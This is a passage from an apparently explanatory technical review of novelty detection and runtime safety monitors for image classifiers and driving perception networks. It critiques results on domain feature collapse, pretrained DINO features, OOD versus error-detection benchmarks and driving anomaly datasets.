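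1. Delete the part of every feature vector that lies outside the class subspace. These parts are short, so distances between vectors hardly change.
2. Compare what is left. By assumption, normal and novel features nearly match there.
3. Moving a feature vector by some amount changes its distance to the *k*-th neighbour by no more than that amount. The two distributions of scores must therefore also nearly match.

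The result follows largely from its assumptions, since distances can be expected to miss novel images that look normal inside the class subspace and have almost no component outside it. The published bound also contains a mistake, because 4τ² limits the change in *squared* distance. The change in distance itself is of order τ, which is larger than τ² when τ is small (for τ = 0.1, τ² is 0.01). The argument still holds as τ approaches zero, but the correct bound is weaker than the published one.

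A small *W*₁ doesn't always mean poor detection, either. If all normal scores lie between 0.010 and 0.012 and all novel scores between 0.020 and 0.022, *W*₁ is only about 0.01, but a threshold of 0.015 separates them perfectly.

This matters because in 38 of 40 dataset splits, novel features had a longer component outside the class subspace than normal features did. That component could still be short enough to satisfy the theorem, but a score that magnifies the narrow directions, as the Mahalanobis distance does, could use it to detect novelty.

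### How badly single-domain networks fail

Yang and colleagues tested networks on eight image collections: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. They trained on about two thirds of the classes in each collection and used the rest as *in-domain* novelty, for example an unfamiliar type of tissue under the same microscope. They used unrelated images, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays, as *out-of-domain* novelty. Their FPR95 is a share of normal images, as in the first section.

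The clearest evidence of collapse comes from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabeled images. When its weights were frozen, a Mahalanobis monitor on its features had an average out-of-domain FPR95 of 1.1%. Ordinary training on the classes of each collection raised this to 22.3% and lowered in-domain FPR95 from 81.2% to 68.3%. The monitor became much worse at detecting images that plainly did not belong, and a little better at detecting new classes of the same kind.

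Effective rank does not predict these failures well. The ResNet-50 networks for colon tissue, clothing and food all had an effective rank slightly below their number of classes, a sign of severe collapse, but their out-of-domain FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score was 12.7%, 6.3% and 52.2%, respectively.

### Teacher-guided training

The repair proposed by Yang and colleagues uses DINOv2 as a teacher for the network that will go into service, the student.

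1. Pass each training image through the frozen teacher to get features *u*.
2. Subtract the overall mean and remove the directions that separate the class means. What remains, *u*_dom, describes things like style, texture and the type of camera.
3. Attach a small extra network to the student that has to predict *u*_dom from the student's features. If *h* is its prediction, the training loss is the usual classification loss plus λ(1 − cos(*h*, *u*_dom)), where λ sets the weight of the extra task.
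4. After training, throw away the teacher and the extra network.

The student has to keep domain information to predict *u*_dom. It needs no extra computation once deployed. The table gives the average FPR95 (in percent) over the eight collections for a ResNet-50.

| Novelty score | Out-of-domain, ordinary training | Out-of-domain, with teacher | In-domain, ordinary training | In-domain, with teacher |
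|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 13.9 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| kNN | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Top softmax probability | 51.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 |

(The paper's text gives 20.1% for kNN with the teacher, which does not match its own table.)

Every score improved, and accuracy on the known classes mostly held up, but it fell 4.1 points on yoga poses. The average effective rank rose on seven of the eight collections. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, the out-of-domain FPR95 for Mahalanobis fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%, perhaps because teacher and student started out identical.

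The frozen teacher is still far better than the student at out-of-domain detection, at 1.1% against 13.9%. An engineer with computing power to spare could run the teacher as a separate filter in front of the classifier's own monitor, as *Domain Feature Collapse* recommends.

In-domain novelty is much harder to detect. No combination of network and score brought the FPR95 below 59%, so a monitor that catches 95% of the new classes would also flag more than half of the ordinary images. Yang and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved. Driving is probably closer to this case, since an unfamiliar type of vehicle would count as in-domain.

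### Larger self-supervised networks

The best reply to all this is to stop using features from a network trained on a few known classes. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used frozen models of three sizes from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They fitted a single mean and covariance matrix to the features of the normal images, without class labels, and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. For the tests on small images, they first shrank everything to 32 by 32 pixels so that resolution could not reveal an image's source. These are some of the AUROC scores, in percent.

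| Normal data | Novel data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD test sets. A very simple monitor, built without class labels or novel images, achieves large gains on the three hardest pairs.

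Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate score, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features to estimate how the density of normal data changes around each point. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the two scores shrank from 9.3 points with the small network to 0.5 with the large one. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features improve. Tests with language models of increasing size showed a similar pattern.

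This is consistent with the main claim of Li and colleagues, which concerns networks trained only on the normal classes. If anything, it confirms their diagnosis, since changing the features helped far more than changing the formula usually does. But it also shows that an engineer can avoid much of the problem by using a network that anyone can download.

It is hard to tell how much of the problem has been solved, because many of the test sets are easy. Barkley and colleagues report nine pairings of small-image datasets, and the large network scores 99.7% or more on seven of them. Success at telling faces from house numbers is little evidence of how well a detector handles near-OOD inputs. The 86.5% score on SSB-hard is a big improvement but still too low for a reliable alarm. If the novelty scores of normal and novel images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that passed 95%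 of the normal images would miss about half of the novel ones.

The network may also have been pretrained on images of the "novel" classes, as with the pretrained detectors on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and found that detection of ImageNet-OOD was much better for networks whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, although their accuracy barely differed. DINOv3's training data very probably included photographs of most things in CIFAR-100, and the experiments by Barkley and colleagues do not control for this.

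Li and colleagues' own experiments on scale are less encouraging. They compared twelve networks, up to the largest DINOv2, with ImageNet as normal and ImageNet-OOD as novel. Even on the largest, the oracle's error was over 5% and had fallen very slowly with size. The best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle on every network, and choosing directions with knowledge of the novel images would have closed much of the gap. So when two detectors agree, as they do on the large DINOv3, they may both be missing the same information. Scale did still help detection. With a threshold that passes 95% of normal images, a score based on the highest raw output missed 80% of ImageNet-OOD on a ResNet-50 and 45% on the largest DINOv2.

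Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a counterpart to the domain-collapse result for networks trained without labels. Self-supervised training gives the network a substitute task, such as matching two altered copies of a photograph. If the network can do that task without some part of the image, and that part is independent of everything the task requires, then fully compressed features contain no information about it. In their example, a network trained on unlabeled faces relied little on eyebrows and mouths, so it could not detect new facial expressions. A test that pairs two very different datasets will not expose this problem, so they propose randomly splitting the classes of a single dataset into normal and novel, so that the two groups overlap in everything except the label.

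Frozen DINOv2 had this trouble with the colon images. It separated them almost perfectly from unrelated pictures, with an FPR95 of 0.35%, but its FPR95 on held-out tissue types was 100%. This was the smallest DINOv2 model, and the gains on ImageNet-200 suggest that a larger one might do better. However, those gains may not carry over to microscope images of tissue, because ImageNet-200 consists of everyday photographs much like the pretraining data.

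## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs catch the network's errors?

The scores in the previous sections measure how well a monitor recognises novel inputs. A passenger cares more about whether the driving network is about to make a mistake, which is a different question. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the task of catching mistakes out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer for input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the right answer, the network's scope is

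*D*_*f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

A perfect OMS monitor flags exactly the inputs outside the network's scope, whereas a perfect OOD monitor flags every novel input. Retraining the network can change its scope, and therefore which inputs an OMS monitor should flag, even if the training data stay the same.

### Novel inputs and wrong outputs

Take the first section's classifier of cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and suppose its training images all show clear weather.

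| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A car in sunshine, labelled "car" | A pedestrian in sunshine, labelled "cyclist" |
| **Novel input** | A car in snow, labelled "car" | A horse, labelled "car" |

A perfect OOD monitor flags the bottom row, and a perfect OMS monitor flags the right-hand column. Both flag the horse. The OOD monitor also flags the snow, which the network handles well, and misses the mislabelled pedestrian. The network is always wrong on new classes, so false alarms like the one for the snow come only from covariate shift.

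It can be hard to say whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps. At the second level, a ResNet's accuracy had dropped by about 13% but was still above 80%, and nothing in the data determines whether such images are OOD. It is usually easier to say whether the network's answer is right, although a badly corrupted photograph of a dog may no longer deserve the label "dog".

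### Three monitors on a small classifier

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) scored monitors on both targets. The classifier was a LeNet, a simple design from the 1990s, with about 100,000 parameters. The paper tested three monitors on it, one at a time. ALOOC uses the input and flags images that it reconstructs badly. Outside-the-box uses an inner layer and flags features that fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. ODIN uses the output and flags low confidence after rescaling the softmax probabilities.

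An alarm cancelled the classifier's answer. The 79 test sets covered new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts such as snow and fog, and adversarial images, which contain small deliberate changes that fool a network.

The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of inputs that the monitor rightly and wrongly accepts, then

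MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The MCC is 1 for a monitor that is always right, about 0 for random alarms and −1 for a monitor that is always wrong. The ten road images in the first section give (3·4 − 2·1) / √(5·4·6·5), or 0.41. Accuracy is easier to inflate. If 80% of inputs are normal, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 80% accurate, but its MCC is taken to be 0.

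A version of the coefficient for many classes can also score a classifier. These are the results on ordinary images, without any novelty.

| System | German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With ALOOC | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With outside-the-box | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With ODIN | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Every monitor made the system worse. The classifier made very few mistakes on the traffic signs, so a monitor could cancel only a few wrong answers but many right ones.

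On novel images, the best Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for telling Belgian traffic signs from German ones was only 0.23. The monitor ALOOC scored 0.81 on German signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in thick fog. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the three monitors are no more accurate than random alarms, and a statistical test showed no significant difference among them.

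Their false positive rates are hard to interpret. ALOOC's is 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test, although the normal images should be the same in both. The tables may swap "positive" and "negative" in places. The MCC is safer to use because such a swap does not change it.

The thresholds are a bigger concern. Ferreira and colleagues found no usable threshold in the original papers for ALOOC or ODIN, so they chose their own from normal data alone. For ALOOC they used the average rebuilding error on each class's training images. Roughly half of normal images could exceed that average, so the poor result may be due more to the threshold than to the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that other thresholds would change the results and that they did not test larger networks. The study is good evidence that a badly tuned monitor can ruin a good classifier, but weaker evidence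 about how well these methods could work.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues avoided the problem of tuning by simulating a detector that makes no mistakes about novelty because it reads the label marking each image as ID or OOD. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as normal data and paired each with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with covariate shift (brightness, blur and coarse pixels) and three with adversarial images. These 27 pairings, each run with two networks (a DenseNet and a ResNet), gave 54 scenarios. Guérin and colleagues then counted how many of the network's errors the detector caught.

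Even with new classes, the detector's median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower still for covariate shift and adversarial images. Precision was 1 for new classes but considerably lower for the other two, because the network often answered correctly on images that the detector rejected.

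These figures depend heavily on the mix of images. Let *e* be the network's error rate on familiar images, *q* its error rate on novel ones, and *r* the number of familiar images for each novel one. A perfect OOD detector flags all the novel images and nothing else, so

recall = *q* / (*q* + *re*)  and  precision = *q*

The table shows some invented cases with a network that gets 5% of familiar images wrong.

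| Kind of novelty | Error rate on novel images | Familiar images per novel image | Share of errors caught | Share of alarms that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 100% | 1 | 95% | 100% |
| New classes | 100% | 9 | 69% | 100% |
| New classes | 100% | 999 | 2% | 100% |
| Mild blur | 20% | 1 | 80% | 20% |

Engineers therefore can't assume that a novelty detector would also have a recall of 0.93 in a car. If nearly all of the car's inputs are familiar, most of its network's errors will probably be on familiar inputs, and even a perfect novelty detector will miss all of those errors. The detector could still be valuable if the few errors it catches are the most dangerous ones.

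### Why the best monitor depends on the target

Suppose a network is tested on 100 sharp images and 100 blurred images, and it gets 10 of the sharp ones and 40 of the blurred ones wrong. Monitor A flags all the blurred images and no others. Monitor B flags 40 blurred images, 36 of which the network got wrong, and 10 sharp images, 8 of which it got wrong.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
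| Novel images caught | 100% | 40% |
| Alarms that are novel images | 100% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 80% | 88% |
| Alarms that are errors | 40% | 88% |

Monitor A detects novelty perfectly, but B is clearly better at catching errors. B's eight alarms on misclassified sharp images count as false alarms in the OOD test, even though they correctly flag the network's errors.

Guérin and colleagues found such changes among six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, outside-the-box, the top softmax probability, an "energy" score computed from the raw outputs, and versions of the last two that first clip unusually high feature values. They compared every pair across the 54 scenarios with a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another. Outside-the-box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for novelty, and the benefit of clipping was clearest when the monitors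 were judged on detecting errors.

Five of the six monitors need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Choosing it this way requires labelled examples of what the monitor should catch, so an engineer may get worse results in practice.

They also tried fitting the monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly. Their ResNet misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but the features of these images are often outliers, so a box that contains every training image has to stretch to include them. Removing them raised the average recall of a simple outside-the-box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68. The gain in recall was statistically clear but small, and they tested it on only one monitor.

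### Larger comparisons

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared a wider range of scores on six image collections. Their measure is the error rate among images on which the monitor's confidence exceeds a cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Lower values are better, and can come from a more accurate classifier as well as a better monitor. The table gives results in percent for a vision transformer, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data.

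| Test images | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Blur, noise and other corruptions | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

For the second row, the network was trained on CIFAR-100's superclasses with one class left out of each, then tested on those classes. Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes but much worse on these unfamiliar members of known superclasses. Across the study, no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline over a realistic range of failures.

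Numerical precision may be part of the reason. Jaeger and colleagues stored the network's raw outputs as 64-bit numbers. With the usual 32 bits, very confident softmax values round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding lowered the error-detection AUROC from 95% to 86%, so older comparisons may have underestimated softmax.

Two other studies had similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that better OOD detection did not necessarily help catch errors on familiar data. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduced the test set of that name, found that seven detectors could not reject most new classes without also rejecting many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

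One response is to use two scores, one for novelty and one for errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by requiring a system to accept only familiar images that the network labels correctly. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and near-OOD images as the novel inputs, the best possible F1 was 67.4% for softmax alone, 56.2% for Mahalanobis distance alone and 67.4% for both together. With far-OOD images, adding a second score to softmax raised F1 from 57.0% to at most 59.2%.

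Even these small gains are optimistic, because this measure uses the thresholds that work best on the test images. In a separate experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues tested on handwritten digits and found that adding a second score to softmax raised F1 by 4.7 points when they chose the thresholds on the digits, but by only 1.6 points when they chose them beforehand using CIFAR-10 as the novel data.

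### Landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, ran an OOD monitor and an OMS monitor side by side on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They call a monitor OOD if it uses only the input and OMS if it uses the network's inner layers or output, so Mahalanobis distance on a network's features is an OMS monitor. Guérin and colleagues instead use the terms for two ways of scoring any monitor.

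The OOD monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and flags an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor draws boxes around the network's last-layer values for correct detections. A third monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the approach the system was designed for. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways the network had not seen in training, and the network made an error on 20.2% of the images. All figures in the table are shares of the full set of images.

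| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD (image statistics) | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS (boxes) | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The OOD and OMS monitors each caught about a fifth of the errors, but the OOD monitor rejected more than twice as many correct outputs. Only 21% of its alarms were for actual errors, compared with 38% for the OMS monitor. Since the network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, random alarms would have done almost as well as the OOD monitor.

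Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images, and the OOD monitor caught far more errors than the OMS monitor. At the medium level of blur, the network failed on 42.1% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these failures because it rejected every image, including the 57.9% that the network got right. The OMS monitor caught fewer than a quarter of the failures.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly the corruption affects the network. Under the strongest noise the network failed on 81.6% of images, so rejecting them all seems sensible. Medium fog raised its error rate only from 20.2% to 26.1%, but the OOD monitor rejected 79% of the foggy images. Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other, and the results support this, since all three together caught nearly half the errors on the uncorrupted images. The researchers also think the monitors reject too many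 correct outputs for a safety-critical system.

### The case for keeping novelty as a target

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should score monitors on the network's errors, because errors are what matter and are easy to count in labelled datasets. This is convincing for a classifier with a good test set, but counting errors requires a correct answer for every input, and some monitors have no task that defines one. Jaeger and colleagues accept an outlier label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and no class labels. A car also has no correct answers to check against while it is driving. A novelty monitor can still pick out unfamiliar scenes for engineers to label, much as Richter and Roy's robot collected new training data in unfamiliar places.

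A correct answer on a strange input may also be luck. Suppose some camera images are so dark that a network with three classes can only guess, and it is right on a third of them. A monitor should reject all of these images, but an error-based test would count a third of those alarms as false. No monitor could avoid this, because nothing in the images shows which guesses will be correct. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) makes a similar argument for flagging covariate shift, because a network can be very confident even when the image no longer contains enough information to justify its answer.

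*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) builds this concern into its definition of model scope. An input is in scope only if the network's inner representation contains the meaningful features that its output normally relies on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if it is correct. This definition fits the dark image well, but engineers must first establish which features the output relies on, which is much harder than checking an answer against a label.

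Lucky guesses matter less if engineers judge the network's accuracy on a whole condition, such as snow or darkness, instead of on single images. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. If the network is right on 98% of snowy images but falls below that level on dark ones, a monitor would accept all the snowy images and reject all the dark ones, including those the network guessed correctly. However, this requires labelled images of each condition, so it can't cover conditions that nobody has thought of.

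The two targets, unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions, are therefore easier to combine than the argument suggests. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing how well monitors catch wrong predictions under every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may do well under one threat and badly under another. New classes would then be tested alongside fog, sensor faults and ordinary mistakes. With driving scenes, researchers can also compare the two targets directly by plotting each image's novelty score against the loss of a network that labels every pixel.

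## What happens when the benchmark uses driving scenes?

After the CIFAR tests, Ranjbar and colleagues tried their monitor on BDD100k, which contains 100,000 images taken from cars in the United States, mostly in San Francisco and New York. The images have labels for the weather and the time of day. Driving research had no agreed set of novel scenes, so the team made its own by leaving a condition out of the training data, much as the one-versus-rest benchmark leaves out nine classes.

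### Rain, dusk and night

The monitor's training set had 12,454 clear daytime frames. The test set had 1,764 more frames of that kind, plus frames from conditions missing from the training data. An autoencoder served as a comparison. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Novel condition | Novel frames | Autoencoder | Ranjbar monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in daytime | 396 | 61.2 | 75.7 |
| Dusk or dawn | 778 | 64.0 | 69.0 |
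| Night | 3,929 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| All three pooled | 5,103 | 75.0 | 78.3 |

The monitor beats the autoencoder in every condition, by 14.5 points in rain but only 2.4 at night. Its night score is surprisingly low, since it rates a clear daytime frame as more novel than a night frame in about one pair in five. Average image brightness would presumably separate most of these pairs, but Ranjbar and colleagues did not test such a simple rule.

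The pooled score says less than it seems to. Every row uses the same 1,764 normal frames, so the pooled AUROC is just the average of the other three, weighted by the number of novel frames:

(396 × 75.7 + 778 × 69.0 + 3,929 × 80.4) / 5,103 = 78.3

Night supplies 77% of the novel frames, so 78.3% is mostly a night score. For a car that drives only by day, rain and dusk alone would give 71.3%. Pooling also hides much of the monitor's advantage. With equal weight for each condition, the monitor scores 75.0% and the autoencoder 67.7%, a gap of 7.3 points instead of 3.3. (The same formula gives 74.6% for the autoencoder's pooled score, slightly below the published 75.0%. The pooled figure may come from a separate training run.)

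### Labels that overlap

Ranjbar and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the labels. Driving conditions overlap more than CIFAR classes such as cat and airplane do, and a road labeled "rainy" may lie under a bright sky. They show frames labeled rain or dusk that look like clear daytime, frames labeled clear daytime that look rainy or dim, and some frames that are simply mislabeled. In their view, a test with such labels can never produce scores as high as one with cleanly separated classes.

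A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share ε of the "novel" frames really look like clear daytime, so the monitor scores them like normal frames. If its AUROC on the other novel frames is *A*, the measured AUROC is

(1 − ε)*A* + 0.5ε

If 10% of the test frames were such frames, an AUROC of 90% would fall to 86%. But for a perfect detector to fall to 80.4%, 39% of the night frames would have to look like clear daytime, which is hard to believe. The figure for dusk is 62%, which is also high but more plausible because dusk shades into day. Wrong labels among the training and normal test frames would lower the scores further. Wrong labels probably explain part of the dusk result but little of the night result.

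### Withheld pedestrians

Nightfall changes nearly every pixel. To test a smaller change, the presence of pedestrians, Ranjbar and colleagues used BDD10k, a subset of 10,000 images in which every pixel has a class label. They trained on 4,571 images without pedestrians and tested on 621 images without pedestrians and 379 with them. The AUROC was 72.6%, which they consider relatively high for such a small visual difference.

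However, images with pedestrians probably also show shops and crossings more often than the other images do, and motorways less often. The monitor could therefore separate the two groups to some extent by recognising busy streets, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

In another version, each training example also included the three preceding frames and the driver's actions (going straight, stopping or slowing, turning left, turning right). This raised the AUROC to 79.2%. Ranjbar and colleagues expected a gain because people drive differently around pedestrians. They added the frames and the actions together, so it is unclear which helped.

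The actions are a questionable clue for a safety monitor. A human driver who slows for a pedestrian has already noticed the pedestrian. If a driving network is in control and fails to detect the pedestrian, it won't slow down, so the monitor won't have that clue when the network fails.

### Is any of this rare?

Night driving, pedestrians and daytime rain are not rare situations. Night frames make up 39% of the 10,000 BDD100k images from which the test frames came, and 38% of the pedestrian experiment's test images contain pedestrians. Daytime rain is less common, at 4%, but any manufacturer would include it in the training data.

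The experiments are still useful because they measure whether a monitor reacts to something missing from its training data. A common condition is a convenient stand-in for a real surprise because it provides many test images. But real surprises may not resemble it; a ladder on the road, for example, leaves most of the image unchanged.

Ranjbar and colleagues also trained the monitor on BDD100k without leaving anything out and looked at some of the frames it rated least likely. Many had odd colours, blur, a misaligned view or something blocking the camera. Others showed a rare road sign, roadworks, a crane, reflections or unusual clouds. A driver would care about the roadworks but not the clouds, and the novelty score doesn't measure that difference. The frames were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the monitor finds things that matter.

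### Novelty against segmentation loss

In their last experiment, Ranjbar and colleagues compared novelty with actual errors. They trained both the monitor and SegNet, a network that labels every pixel, on 729 clear daytime images from BDD10k. They then plotted SegNet's loss on each test image against the image's novelty score, using both day and night images.

The loss generally rose with novelty, with some scatter. Ranjbar and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

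Even a strong correlation would be ambiguous, because the plot mixes day and night. If SegNet does worse at night and the monitor gives night images higher scores, the plot slopes upwards even if the scores are unrelated to difficulty among the night images. A car can tell that it is night from a clock, so a useful monitor would have to pick out the dangerous night scenes. A separate correlation for the night images would show whether it does.

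### Pretrained networks as driving monitors

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They combined features from each of 19 frozen networks with five scoring rules, and each combination gave every frame a single score. The networks came from four families: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, which finds the objects that a text describes. The normal data were clear-weather frames from Cityscapes or ACDC, a driving dataset that pairs good and bad weather at the same locations.

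The novel frames covered three kinds of shift:

- New objects, either real obstacles on German streets (a dataset called Lost and Found) or objects that a generative network had painted into Cityscapes frames.
- New conditions, including synthetic fog, rain and lens flare, and real fog, night, rain and snow.
- Both together, using frames from India and from a set of staged obstacles called RoadObstacle21.

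One of the five scoring rules tells us something about the Ranjbar monitor. It takes the average cosine similarity between a frame and all *n* training frames. If *v* and *v*ᵢ are their feature vectors, scaled to length 1, this is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ*v* = *m*ᵀ*v*

where *m* is the average of the training vectors. The Ranjbar monitor ranks images by μᵀ*v*, and μ is simply *m* scaled to length 1, so the two rules produce the same ranking on the same features.

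The most successful rule in the benchmark was a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network *g* that learns to reshape the training features into a standard bell curve. The density of a feature vector *z* is then

*p*(*z*) = *N*(*g*(*z*); 0, *I*) · |det *J*(*z*)|

where *N* is the standard normal density and *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, which corrects for how much *g* stretches the space around *z*. A flow can follow curved or separate groups of normal images that a single mean direction cannot describe.

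The table compares, in percent, how the two rules perform on features from the larger Grounding DINO network. "Missed" is the share of novel frames accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal frames.

| Novel frames | Average similarity, AUROC | Average similarity, missed | Flow, AUROC | Flow, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 88 | 47 | 95 | 16 |
| Painted objects | 60 | 83 | 99 | 2 |
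| Light fog | 58 | 85 | 86 | 36 |
| Heavy fog | 84 | 38 | 100 | 0 |

Relying on a single mean direction loses a great deal with these features, but it isn't always the worse choice. With the largest convolutional version of CLIP, average similarity missed 24% of Lost and Found frames, while the flow missed 37%.

Light fog was the hardest condition. The best combination of network and rule missed 36% of the foggy frames, and the worst missed 92%, close to the 95% that random scores would miss. This may not be a serious failure, because a driving network may work well in light fog, but Keser and colleagues did not check how much the fog affected one.

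Real weather could be harder to detect than synthetic weather. The flow in the table caught every frame with synthetic raindrops on the lens but missed 35% of ACDC's rain frames, which mostly show wet roads after the rain. It missed only 2% of the real night frames.

Older detectors did much worse. Keser and colleagues applied the "energy" score to a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and got an AUROC of only 50% on Lost and Found. Autoencoders scored between 42% and 77% on the same frames. The 2022 driving experiments compared the Ranjbar monitor only with an autoencoder, which is a fairly weak baseline.

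Some of the new scores look too good. Most of the networks missed almost none of the Indian or RoadObstacle21 frames, but these frames come from different places and cameras, so a detector could be recognising their source, as the colour detector did with CIFAR-10. A generative network may also leave traces around the objects it paints. Lost and Found is a fairer test because it uses the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Even there, a monitor that scores whole frames could be reacting to the streets instead of the obstacles. Testing it on frames of the same streets without the obstacles would show which it is reacting to.

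Keser and colleagues also tested whether the flow's score predicts errors. They trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes, ran them on the Indian frames and kept only the frames that the flow rated most familiar. Their measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either of them covers, and then averages over the classes. For a ResNet-50 network, the results were:

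| Share of frames kept | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 43.6 |
| 75% | 44.7 |
| 50% | 46.9 |
| 25% | 49.4 |

This is better evidence than the 2022 plot because all the frames come from one dataset, which rules out a simple difference between familiar and unfamiliar datasets as the cause of the trend. But the system has to reject three frames out of four to gain less than six points, and something else has to drive the car during the rejected frames.

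### Finding the object in the frame

A score for the whole frame doesn't show where the problem is. Ranjbar and colleagues sketched an extension that divides an image into segments and scores each one. In four example images, it highlighted nearby pedestrians, a dirty windscreen, the reflection of a taxi's receipt printer and a sign reflected on the bonnet. They did not measure how often it works.

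Other researchers have built test sets in which a monitor must give a novelty score to every pixel. In 2021, Chan, Lis and colleagues, in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, introduced two of the best known, RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21. These sets treat the 19 Cityscapes classes as normal. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, list the main alternatives, which get their anomalies in different ways:

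- Fishyscapes has one part with objects pasted into Cityscapes images and another part that reuses the staged obstacles of Lost and Found.
- RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of staged obstacles, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Switzerland and Germany.
- RoadAnomaly21 has 100 photographs from the web, with 26 kinds of anomaly that include animals and unfamiliar vehicles.
- CODA takes unusual objects from existing driving datasets and marks them with boxes.

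Pasting an object into a driving scene takes little effort and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, but Chan and colleagues consider the results unrealistic. Staged photographs are real, but a large set of them can have little variety. The Lost and Found test set has 1,203 images but only 13 scenes and nine kinds of object, because many of the images are frames from the same videos. Children and bicycles also count as anomalies in this test set, even though Cityscapes contains both.

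CODA's objects are the most natural because cars encountered them in ordinary traffic. But Nekrasov and colleagues point out that some of them, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data. In that case, a monitor may be right to accept a cone.

### Scores for pixels and for obstacles

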